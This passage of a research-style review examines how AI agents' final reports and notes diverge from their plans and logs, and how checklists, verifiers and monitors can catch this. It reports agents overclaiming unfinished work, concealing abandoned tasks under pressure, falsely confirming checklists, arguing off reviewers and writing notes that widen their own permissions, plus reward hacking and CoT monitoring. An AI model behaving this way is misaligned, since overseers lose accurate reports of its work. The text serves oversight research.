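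Two of the three measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, even if other steps come in between.

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ steps in the plan

omission = 1 − logged actions the report refers to ÷ all logged actions

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ steps in the report

Divergence is zero when the agent carried out every planned step in order. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Here is a small invented session:

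| Record | Content | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the settings, edit the login page, run the tests | Read, write, execute |
| Log | Reads the settings, reads the login page, edits it, reads it again, edits it again | Read, read, write, read, write |
| Report | "I edited the login page and all tests pass" | Write, execute |

The plan and the log share "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The report refers to one of the five logged actions, so omission is 0.8. Both steps in the report appear in the plan, but only one appears in the log, because the agent reported a test run that it had planned but never did. Repair is therefore (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.5.

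### What the sessions showed

In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, divergence averaged 0.357. This figure and the 27.7% of planned steps that agents abandoned are both approximate. The comparison uses only types of step, so an agent that planned to read the payments code but read the introduction instead would count as having followed its plan. But a manual check found that 33 of 171 extracted plan steps were not in the agent's text, which could make agents seem to follow their plans less closely than they did. The researchers also counted statements made partway through a session as plans, so many of the plans were not written before the work began.

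Omission averaged 0.906, which is where the figure of one action in eleven comes from. The measure covers only actions that the agent performed, so it doesn't show how many duties agents skipped. Much of the omission is due to the reports being short. Each claim could match only one action, so a typical report, with four claims for 59 actions, would have an omission of 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, even if every claim were accurate and referred to a different action.

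Developers who rely on the report still learn little about what the agent did. A model given only the report reconstructed the types of action in the log with an average F1 score of 0.202. Reports were 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Reports resembled the plan more than the log in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. The median repair score, which is positive when the report is closer to the plan, was zero. The score was higher in sessions where agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.548), and in the sessions that departed furthest, reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the actual work.

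Part of this rise is built into the formula. When divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in the log in order, so any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair can't be positive. But the formula doesn't force repair to be positive when divergence is high, so the reports in those sessions are better evidence of drift. If agents do tend to report what they planned, a list written in advance gives them a ready-made account of work they may not have done, which is another reason for each status to point to the log.

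Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used a language model to decide whether the log supported claims that their simpler rules couldn't match, but the model often disagreed with a human coder. Of 99 such claims coded by hand, the model judged 67% supported and the human 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the human rejected, and rejected only seven that the human accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. The omission figure is less affected, since a lenient model would make reports seem to mention more actions than they did.

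### When a departure becomes deception

SPADE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Bu and colleagues, measures spontaneous deception by comparing what agents plan with what they do. An agent can also depart from its plan innocently, as when it finds a better method halfway through. To distinguish deception from an innocent change, an overseer needs to know what the agent told the user about the change.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with what the agents had seen and done in simulated applications such as Gmail and Spotify. The 477 tasks put the agent under some pressure, such as a notice threatening its future eligibility for work, but always left it an honest way to respond. A judging model did not count a failure as deceptive if the agent reported it. It classed an omission as concealment only if the agent already knew the missing fact and its report implied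 that it was complete or otherwise called for disclosing that fact.

Among AgentDecept runs with a clear verdict, the rate of deception ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was 1.7% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Most of the deceptive reports contained false claims, and a smaller share concealed something. Opus 5 did much worse in OverclaimBench, where it misled the user in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews. The AgentDecept runs were fairly short, averaging 16 turns, which may partly explain the difference.

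In one of the concealments, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add and remove items on a Spotify playlist. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Every sentence in such a report can be true, so a reader can find the omission only by comparing the report with the user's request. If the agent had written its own list after seeing the notice, it might have listed only the additions.

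### Who should write the list?

| Source of the list | What it captures well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | What the user asked for explicitly | Needs the user took for granted |
| A specification | Requirements the team agreed in advance | Requirements nobody wrote down |
| A mechanical listing, such as a directory | Every file in the folder | Files elsewhere, and what to look for in each file |
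| The agent | Items that take judgement to identify | Anything the agent overlooks |

A list generated by a script is the safest option where one is possible, because the script can run before the agent starts and the agent cannot influence the list's contents. Most tasks also have requirements that no script can list, and models do not yet identify these reliably.

In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *RubricBench* (2026), experts read 1,147 requests to a chatbot and wrote short lists of conditions that a good answer had to meet. Five methods that used language models to write such lists recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the experts' conditions. The best of the five started from general criteria that people had chosen. In one case, a user asked for code to convert every database query from one language to another. The experts' list required the chatbot to acknowledge that this was unrealistic,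 while the model's list called for particular software libraries.

The models' lists also led to worse judgements. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better of two answers 58.0% of the time with its own list and 85.3% of the time with the experts' list. Generating more lists did not close the gap. These models are no longer current, and criteria for a chatbot's answer are harder to identify than the files in a folder. Even so, an agent that writes its own list may leave out requirements that the user thought too obvious to mention.

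If an agent leaves an item off its list, the overseer has no blank entry to notice and the agent has no reminder to do the work. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found signs of the second problem when they gave bug-fixing agents different plans. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it, and check the fix. When the plan left out the reproduction step, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did that step less consistently than when they had no plan, and they fixed fewer bugs.

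Research tasks vary in how well an agent can list the items. In Jeong's *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), web agents had to find every member of a closed set, such as the teams in a league, and fill in a table about them. In one example, the F1 score was 92.8 for finding the members but only 53.7 for filling in entire rows correctly, so an agent may produce a good list and still do much of the work badly. For questions with no closed set, *DeepSearchQA* (2026) points out that an agent combining information from hundreds of sources gets no clear signal that its search is complete, so its list can only be provisional.

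A second pass can fill some of the gaps in a draft list. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) has a model split the request into single requirements and mark each as covered, partly covered or uncovered by the draft. The model then writes new items for the gaps. Scores from the full procedure, which includes several other steps, agreed with scores from experts' lists 9% better than the best competing method's did. An agent's scaffold could run the same check before work starts, and the user could then review the result. The check would catch a sentence of the request that the agent had overlooked, but not a need that the user never expressed.

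### What happened when clinical trials fixed their lists in advance

Medical researchers have long been expected to list the outcomes a clinical trial will measure, such as deaths within a year, before the trial begins. The list goes in a public database that records the date. This is meant to stop researchers from choosing which results to report after seeing them.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers kept to these lists in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) or, if no suitable protocol was public, with its registry entry.

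| | Promised in advance | Missing from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes (the main ones) | 97 | 19 |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 367 |

The papers also added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed a correction. Registration made it possible to find the dropped outcomes, though it had not stopped researchers from dropping them.

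Someone still had to look for the omissions, and checking each trial took between one and seven hours. A second researcher and a senior colleague went over the first researcher's work. The starting list was also sometimes unclear. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. The journals published only 23 of the 58 correction letters, and one journal told the team that interested readers could make the comparison themselves.

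Language models could make the comparison much cheaper. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* used them to compare registered outcomes with the results posted on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The models identified 96.1% of the missing outcomes, at an estimated cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. The judges of clinical notes did far worse when asked an open question about what was missing. The models had the registration as a list to check against, although results posted on a registry are probably easier to match than the text of a journal article.

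Whether an outcome is dropped from a clinical trial report depends partly on the result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which negative findings were strongly associated with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones. An agent's report could be similarly biased if the agent tends to leave out whatever makes the job look unfinished.

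The comparison with trials has limits. A researcher may have measured an outcome and decided not to publish it, while an agent may never have done the work. Checking the agent's report against the list shows which items are missing, but the overseer needs the log to find out whether the agent did that work.

The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which sets out the current rules for trial reports, tells researchers to give the trial's registration number and date and to say where readers can find the protocol. An agent's final report could likewise link to the original list and state when the scaffold saved it.

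### When the plan should change

Some journal editors objected that COMPare was too rigid. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", because researchers may later find that an outcome was a poor choice. Goldacre and colleagues replied that the reporting rules allow changes as long as researchers declare and explain them in the paper. They had counted declared changes as correct reporting, but researchers rarely declared changes and identified only 13.7% of the new outcomes as new.

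Agents also have good reasons to depart from a plan. Liu and colleagues found that every model they tested could fix some bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases they examined, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test, and the agent then kept changing the code to satisfy that test. Between 4 and 16 of the 497 bugs per model showed this pattern consistently across repeated runs. Agents also overrode poor plans. When the plan put fixing the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first.

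The coding sessions also showed no link between departing from a plan and later corrections by developers (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). This is a good argument against forcing agents to follow every step they write down. It doesn't show that agents can safely drop required items, because if an agent never built a feature, there is no code for the developer to change.

Agents should be free to change their methods, but should record any change to the list of required items. If an agent decides that an item is unnecessary, it should mark the item "skipped" rather than delete it, so the user can see the decision and overrule it. If the agent discovers more work, it can add an item and say where it came from.

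Some changes may need permission. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design that keeps numbered versions of each plan, links them to the user's original intent, and keeps a separate record of what the agent did. If a plan changes after approval, the system may have to check it against its policies again. Stopping for approval at every change would defeat the purpose of leaving an agent to work alone, but a user could require approval for changes to a few important items and review the rest afterwards.

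For that review, the overseer needs the list as it stood before the agent began. When researchers had amended a trial's registry entry, the COMPare team used the registry's archive to find the last version from before the trial started. An agent's scaffold can keep a similar archive by saving a copy of the list before the first action, somewhere the agent can't overwrite it.

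## Does a required checklist make agents do the work?

A saved list lets an overseer see which items an agent dropped, but users would rather the agent dropped fewer. Experiments suggest that agents carry out more of a procedure when software enforces it, and that small models improve the most. Hardly anyone has tested whether a checklist also makes agents report more of what they skip.

### Two effects that need separate counts

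Suppose an agent reviewing 100 files leaves 12 unread and doesn't mention them. With a required checklist, it might read nine of the 12 and still not mention the other three, which improves the work. Or it might leave all 12 unread but mark them "not reached", which improves the disclosure. To tell these changes apart, a researcher has to count the omissions and how many of them the agent disclosed. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did when Smyth and colleagues made agents use subagents.

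No published experiment seems to have required a coverage file of some agents but not others and counted both outcomes. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write documentation for software users, mentions scratch notes and explicit verification as possible remedies for agents that stop investigating too soon. Its researchers tried both informally but made no controlled comparison and drew no conclusion.

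The closest test is in *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (2026), which studies search agents answering questions with several conditions, such as finding a film by a certain director that came out before 1990 and won a particular prize. The agents often answered before verifying every condition. Adding LiveLedger, a tracker that shows the agent the state of each condition as it works, cut underverified answers by up to 26.5% and raised accuracy by up to 11.6%. Those are the best results, not averages, and a question has far fewer conditions than a large file review has files. The figures also don't measure whether agents told the user which conditions they hadn't verified.

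Requiring agents to report as they work may have a similar effect. Shin (2026) found in *The Compliance Gap* that five of six older models never followed an instruction to read files one by one, but did so at least half the time when they had to report on each file before opening the next.

A list may help partly because the agent can use it to decide when to stop. *DoGBench* cites research in which models relied on superficial stopping rules, such as the number of turns they had taken, instead of checking whether they had found the decisive fact.

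### Delivering a procedure one step at a time

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested what happens when software enforces a written procedure. In one condition, the agent's system prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released one step at a time, and the agent had to report the result of each step before it received the next. Both conditions used the same procedures, so every agent had a checklist of sorts.

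The 15,475 trials covered 13 kinds of business task, such as classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. Schabert and Peters counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the tools they expected the task to need. They left one domain out of this analysis because its procedure branched too widely. The table compares giving the agent the whole procedure in the prompt with giving it single steps.

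| Model | Runs that followed the procedure | Change in all correct answers | Change in correct answers that followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | +2.3 points | +6.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | −2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | −4.7 points | −2.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | −3.8 points | −1.7 points |

The small model gained because it could carry out each step but often failed to work through a long procedure on its own. About two-thirds of its 6.5-point gain came from answers it had previously got right by a shortcut. Its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of overall accuracy.

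Shortcuts were most common in a domain called "know your business". When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of correct answers in that domain, depending on the model, came from runs that had bypassed the procedure. When the models were given single steps instead, the share fell to between 0% and 8%. Schabert and Peters describe the shortcut answers as reached without a single prescribed check, but their measure includes any run that called fewer than half of the expected tools.

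Giving DeepSeek single steps stopped the shortcuts but did not increase the number of correct answers that had been properly checked. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it got 73 of the domain's 90 tasks right but bypassed the procedure in 36 of them, which left 37 correct answers with the checks done. With single steps, it got 35 right and bypassed none. A company that looked only at accuracy would think the agent had become much worse, but a company required to carry out the checks could not have defended the 36 answers that skipped them.

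Calling half of the tools is a lenient standard for a study of omissions. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two of the larger models scored lower with single steps, GLM falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi from 89% to 83%. They warn against relying on this stricter measure, because the benchmark doesn't specify which tools each task needs, and the result depends on which runs they use to work that out. The experiment therefore shows that enforcement stops agents from skipping most of a procedure, but not whether it makes a capable agent less likely to skip one step in ten, which is closer to the typical silent omission.

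It also can't show how much of the effect comes from enforcement, because agents that received one step at a time also had shorter instructions to deal with and some extra guidance. Schabert and Peters had also used records from the step-by-step runs to correct errors in the procedures. They did not measure whether agents told the user about skipped steps.

In a preliminary study, Schabert and Peters made the procedures more precise by adding exact tool names, decision thresholds and capitalised words such as "MUST". DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 82.6%, but the share of its correct answers that bypassed the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%. They suggest that the detailed text let the model infer some answers without calling the tools. A checklist that explains exactly how to reach each result may similarly let an agent fill it in without doing the work.

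### Refusing to accept "done"

A scaffold can also leave the agent to work as it likes and check the list at the end. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, built a scaffold of this kind for agents that operate desktop computers:

1. At the start, a model turns the user's request into a short list of required outcomes, each marked as pending.
2. The agent works on them and can claim that it has achieved one, but only a separate verifier can change the status, after looking at evidence such as files, spreadsheet cells or the screen.
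3. When the agent claims that the whole task is done, the scaffold checks that every required outcome has been verified.
4. An auditing model then receives the request and the evidence, without the agent's plan or reasoning, and tries to refute the claim.

In one task, the agent had to fill in a spreadsheet with the host city of three machine-learning conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019, 21 cells in all. It claimed to be done after filling in eight. The auditor rejected the claim and accepted the task only after the agent had filled in all 21. Without the scaffold, the agent left most of the cells blank and pasted a search query into one of them.

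This example illustrates well how a completion check works, but it is a single case, and the comparison run lacked the entire scaffold, including the check. The full StructAgent scaffold raised one model's success rate on a set of desktop tasks from 31.6% to 62.2% and a stronger model's from 75.2% to 78.9%. Wu and colleagues did not test StructAgent with only the final check removed, so the check's share of those gains is unknown.

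The closest evidence is a comparison of two verifiers at the final check, using 354 runs with known outcomes. A verifier that saw only screenshots accepted 67% of the tasks that the agent had completed. One that could also inspect files, cell values and similar evidence accepted 81%, and its F1 score was 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the screenshot-only verifier. These figures imply that just under 30% of the tasks the second verifier accepted were incomplete, so a user should not treat a pass as proof of completion.

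If the first model leaves part of a vaguer request off the list, the auditor can still check the user's wording, but the list won't help it find the missing part.

### One practitioner's attempts to get agents to finish

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt describes trying to make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 finish long tasks. He gives no counts. He mostly used the models on hard tasks with results that are difficult to check, and he often left them to run alone for long periods. He expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

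Greenblatt found that reports on unfinished work often contained a long list of everything the agent had done, sometimes with tick marks. The list gave him little information but strongly implied that the job was complete. Like any list written after the work, it didn't show what the agent had left out, which tended to be the harder parts, especially where a failure would not be obvious.

For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets the program do other things while it waits for a slow operation. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it tested nothing. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had converted the program, it said it hadn't.

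This was typical in his experience. When he asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not. Agents were less forthcoming with other models. When a reviewing model pointed out missing work, the agent might reply that the work was for later, that it had already documented the limitation, or that it was short of time, even though there was no time limit.

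Greenblatt tried a series of countermeasures, with these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Written instructions to be thorough and not stop early | The agent often ignored them |
| A checklist to complete before finishing | Some improvement, but the agent would fix a few problems and skip the remaining steps |
| A separate agent to review the work | Further improvement, though the first agent argued its way out of some findings |
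| A stop hook, which keeps the agent running until it states that it has completed the checklist | The agent followed the checklist better, but sometimes made the statement when it was false |
| A planning agent that splits up the work and adds a task for anything missing | Also helped |

He had to close loopholes as he went, making the agent restart the checklist from the top whenever it fixed something and avoiding mentioning time or a tight budget, because the agent used both as reasons to stop. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall, because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, it still skipped parts of the task. He settled on a shorter checklist and had other agents check the work separately. This mostly solved the problem, but made the work slower and the output more bloated.

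Some readers who replied to the essay disagreed about what the behavior means. An employee of an AI company accepted the observations but argued that current models don't plan ways to cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they don't plan to cover them up. Another reader compared the agents to employees who oversell their work to win promotion, and thought the habit might be easier to correct in software than in a company. Another noted that Anthropic had announced improvements in many of these behaviors with its next model, Opus 4.7. The later Opus 5 still misled the user in most of its incomplete file reviews in OverclaimBench.

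The admissions are encouraging for checklists, whatever the agents' motive. A checklist row such as "Did you read this file in full?" is a direct question, and agents seem to be more honest when asked directly than when left to volunteer information. But most of the admissions in the essay came in reply to a person, and the false statements at the stop hook suggest that agents may be less candid when they have to fill in a form to finish the task.

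### What surgical checklists did for people

The best-known evidence on whether checklists change what people do comes from surgery. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that had adopted a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

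The teams also did more of the steps. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. That is a large improvement, but more than four in ten patients still missed at least one measure. The study compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the effect.

A 2014 study by Urbach and colleagues of 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, found a much smaller effect. They compared the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

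Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. Staff may also have filled in the form without performing the steps. Levy and colleagues found this in 2012, when they observed 142 operations on children. The hospital's records showed that every team had completed the part of the checklist due before the first incision. None had carried out all of it, and on average they performed four of the 13 items.

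Developers of agents could make the same mistake if they judge a coverage file by how many rows are filled in. Levy and colleagues had to put observers in the operating room to find out whether the steps marked complete had been done, but developers can check the tool-call log.

### What a checklist costs and when to leave it out

Delivering Schabert and Peters' procedures one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as putting everything in the prompt, and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. Most of the extra cost came from sending the model the whole conversation again at each step. Prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its processing of text the model has already read, would reduce this cost considerably, but Schabert and Peters did not use it.

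The added cost is small for short tasks. Kimi's cost rose from $0.021 to $0.044 per task, or an extra $23 per 1,000 tasks, and its time rose from 37 to 81 seconds per task. The lost accuracy may matter more, since Kimi would get about 38 fewer answers right out of 1,000. Roughly 21 of those would have been shortcut answers that a company might not want to rely on anyway. The other 17 are a real loss if the difference is not due to chance.

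A coverage file that the agent updates as it works should add less overhead than this, because the agent doesn't have to split the work into separate deliveries. The file still takes up room in the context window, and Greenblatt's experience with Opus 4.6 shows that a long list can draw an agent's effort away from the task. Someone also has to read the file or pay for a model to read it.

Giving agents one step at a time is hardest to justify when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. It lowered the rate of correct, procedure-following answers by an average of 21.6 points in video classification and 14.0 points in one version of a referral-abuse task. Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to agents being unable to look ahead in a branching procedure. But the rate rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked traffic, where agents had often bypassed the procedure. A list that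 agents can see in full and work through in any order might avoid some of the losses, but the experiment did not include one.

A checklist also adds little when the user can test the result directly and doesn't care how the agent reached it. If the job is to make a program run twice as fast without changing its output, a speed test and a comparison of outputs will show whether the agent succeeded. A company that must verify the identity of its business customers can't judge the agent's work by its answer alone, because a correct answer looks the same whether or not the agent did the checks.

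Enforcing a faulty checklist can be worse than having none. In a warehouse task that Schabert and Peters excluded from their main results, the tool for checking barcodes disagreed with the benchmark's answers in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that followed the procedure step by step used the tool's results and got 45% of the tasks right. When the same model had the whole procedure in its prompt, it ignored the tool, read the answer from the input data, and got 57% right. The researchers discovered the fault from the step-by-step records, which showed the agent following the procedure and still getting the wrong answer.

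## Are an agent's notes a true account of what it did?

Agents often rely heavily on their own notes, even when the notes are wrong. An overseer therefore can't assume a note is accurate just because the agent acted on it, and has to compare the note with the log. Training that rewards agents for notes that look complete can also make the notes less truthful.

### Accurate notes and notes the agent uses

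Suppose the agent writes "archive folder: 12 files, none read yet" halfway through the billing-service audit. The entry is accurate, but the agent never looks at the entry again, and its final report describes a full review. The agent would have acted the same way without the entry, but an overseer who reads it will find the gap.

Now suppose the agent only lists the names of the files in the folder and writes "archive folder: done". The scaffold clears the context window, and in the next session the agent reads the entry and moves on to another folder. This time a false entry determined what the agent did next.

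To find omissions, an overseer mainly needs accurate notes. Whether the agent uses them also matters, but less directly. An agent that depends on its notes may do worse work if they are wrong, so it has some reason to get them right. In the archive example, though, the agent had no way to notice any harm to its work from the false entry.

Most research on this subject concerns faithfulness, which is how far a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its behaviour. In a coverage file, faithfulness matters most for the "reason if skipped" column. A reader can confirm from the log that the agent never opened a file, but not whether it skipped the file because nothing else used it or because it was in a hurry to finish.

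### Deleting, altering and rewording the reasoning

To find out whether a model uses its written reasoning, researchers change the text and see whether the behaviour changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model that answered multiple-choice questions after writing a few sentences of reasoning, known as a chain of thought. They made four kinds of change:

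- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model used the altered sentence to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

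How much the model relied on its reasoning varied between tasks. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. The two sensitivity scores below are roughly the average chance that cutting or corrupting the reasoning changed the answer.

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Sensitivity to cuts | Sensitivity to mistakes |
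|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Mixed exam questions | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy science questions | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could answer the easy science questions without any reasoning, so it had little need for the reasoning it wrote. On the logic questions, it relied on its reasoning even though the reasoning hardly helped. Dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit seemed to come from its content. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on their reasoning less.

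These tests measure whether a model uses what it wrote to reach its answer, not whether what it wrote is true. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model may settle on an answer first and still describe its reasons correctly afterwards.

### From faithfulness to monitorability

Later researchers looked for what the reasoning left out. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question and picked out the cases where the model had evidently used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Leaving out the hint is similar to a silent omission, because the explanation can look complete without mentioning what decided the answer.

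METR found a more encouraging result in August 2025 when it made the hints harder to use. When the model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint. Written reasoning seems to reveal more when the model needs it to do the task.

An overseer may only need to detect a particular kind of misbehaviour from the text, which researchers call monitorability, rather than get a full account of the model's reasons. In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one model check another's reasoning on coding tasks for reward hacking (getting the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task). The monitor caught 95% of the hacks when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked as a monitor even though it was weaker than the model it was watching.

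Developers aren't sure monitorability will last. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) said the company was preparing for its possible loss, in which case it would probably rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get around them. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps.

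Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any other current model. An agent has even more control over its notes, because it writes them deliberately and often knows that someone will read them.

### Notes the agent has to reread

One reason to expect more from notes than from ordinary written reasoning is that an agent relies on them more. A model answering a science question still has the question in front of it and can often reach the answer without writing out its reasoning. But an agent that has lost its context can't remember which files it opened. Any reasoning it didn't write down is lost when the session ends, so the next session has to learn about that work from notes or other saved records.

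An early experiment with separate contexts gives this idea some support. In factored decomposition, a model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each in its own context, and combines the written answers. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports that corrupting this text changed the final answer more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did.

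*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent whose text memory had a size limit. When a rewrite condensed the memory, the agent recalled 76% of what the researchers asked about. Without the rewrite, it recalled 14%, because the limit had removed most of what it had seen. When the researchers corrupted details in 40% of the turns, recall fell to 60%. Random text had no consistent effect, although it altered about as many of the turns that contained answers as the corrupted details did. The agent may have been able to ignore obvious nonsense but not a plausible wrong detail. If so, an item wrongly marked "done" in a coverage file could do more damage than a garbled row.

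An agent can reread a note without following it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents ignored or misread summaries of their past experience. An agent that reads "archive folder: done" could still decide to open the folder again.

To test a coverage file directly, researchers could copy an agent's files just before a reset and change one row in each copy. They might delete the row for a file the agent hadn't read, or change its status from "not reached" to "read in full", and see whether the next session opens the file. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) uses a similar method for stored facts. The test deletes the record that Emma lives in Chicago and repeats the question of where she lives. As a control, it changes an unrelated record, which shouldn't affect the answer.

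A fair comparison would also need a second group of agents that has the same altered notes but keeps its context. If notes matter more after a reset, altering them should affect this group less than the agents whose context was cleared. None of the memory studies described here made that comparison. They show that agents use notes from earlier sessions, but not that clearing the context makes those notes more revealing.

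### Notes that agents follow although they are wrong

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that heavy use doesn't make a note accurate. In the study, agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

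The researchers then started a fresh session, loaded the note and gave the agent a task with much higher stakes, such as changing a payment, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 went ahead without checking in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%.

Many of the notes had turned a remark about one chore into a general rule. One of Sonnet's notes told future sessions to "Just proceed". Across 599 notes, 93.0% gave the agent broader permission than the user had. Liang and colleagues define this kind of error by comparing two sets:

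sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

Here sc(H) is the set of situations in which the user's instruction applies, and sc(m) is the set covered by the note. The formula means that the note covers at least one situation that the instruction doesn't. A coverage file can also be too broad, by marking a file as read when the agent didn't read it. Similarly, the entry "Checked the payments code" is too broad if the agent opened only half of that code.

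Accurate records did not remove the problem. When agents got the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note, they still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs. The breadth of a note also didn't consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely. An overseer who reads only the notes may therefore misjudge what the agent will do with them.

The study concerns users' preferences and procedures. Agents may be more accurate when they note which files they have read, because that is a simpler factual claim. But the results show that a note can be false even when the agent depends on it.

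Links to the original records can help the agent too. Lee and colleagues studied 355 cases in which an agent solved a task three times without memory, then failed it with memory. In 52% of cases, a judging model traced the failure to a stored lesson the agent had followed, most often because the lesson was wrong. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the raw record of the run it came from, so the agent can look up what happened.

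| Memory | Average score | Failed tasks it could usually solve without memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their source runs | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The agents with links also had instructions to look up the source when a lesson was unclear, came from a failed run or conflicted with another, so the links may not account for the whole improvement. In the simulated text worlds, agents opened the linked records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. A coverage file with evidence pointers could similarly let an agent in a new session check an entry before relying on it.

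### Agents that agree to a procedure and don't follow it

Shin's *The Compliance Gap*, from May 2026, examines a promise that is easy to check against a log. A user tells an agent to open each file individually. The agent agrees, then makes one call that processes all 50 files together. Shin measures the difference:

compliance gap = share of sessions in which the agent claims to follow the procedure − share in which the log shows that it did

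Under the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but used the batch tool in all ten, the largest possible gap between what it said and what it did. Across 2,031 sessions, compliance depended strongly on the task.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| File reading | Read each file individually | 0% |
| Privacy | Find and mask personal data before analysing it | 4% |
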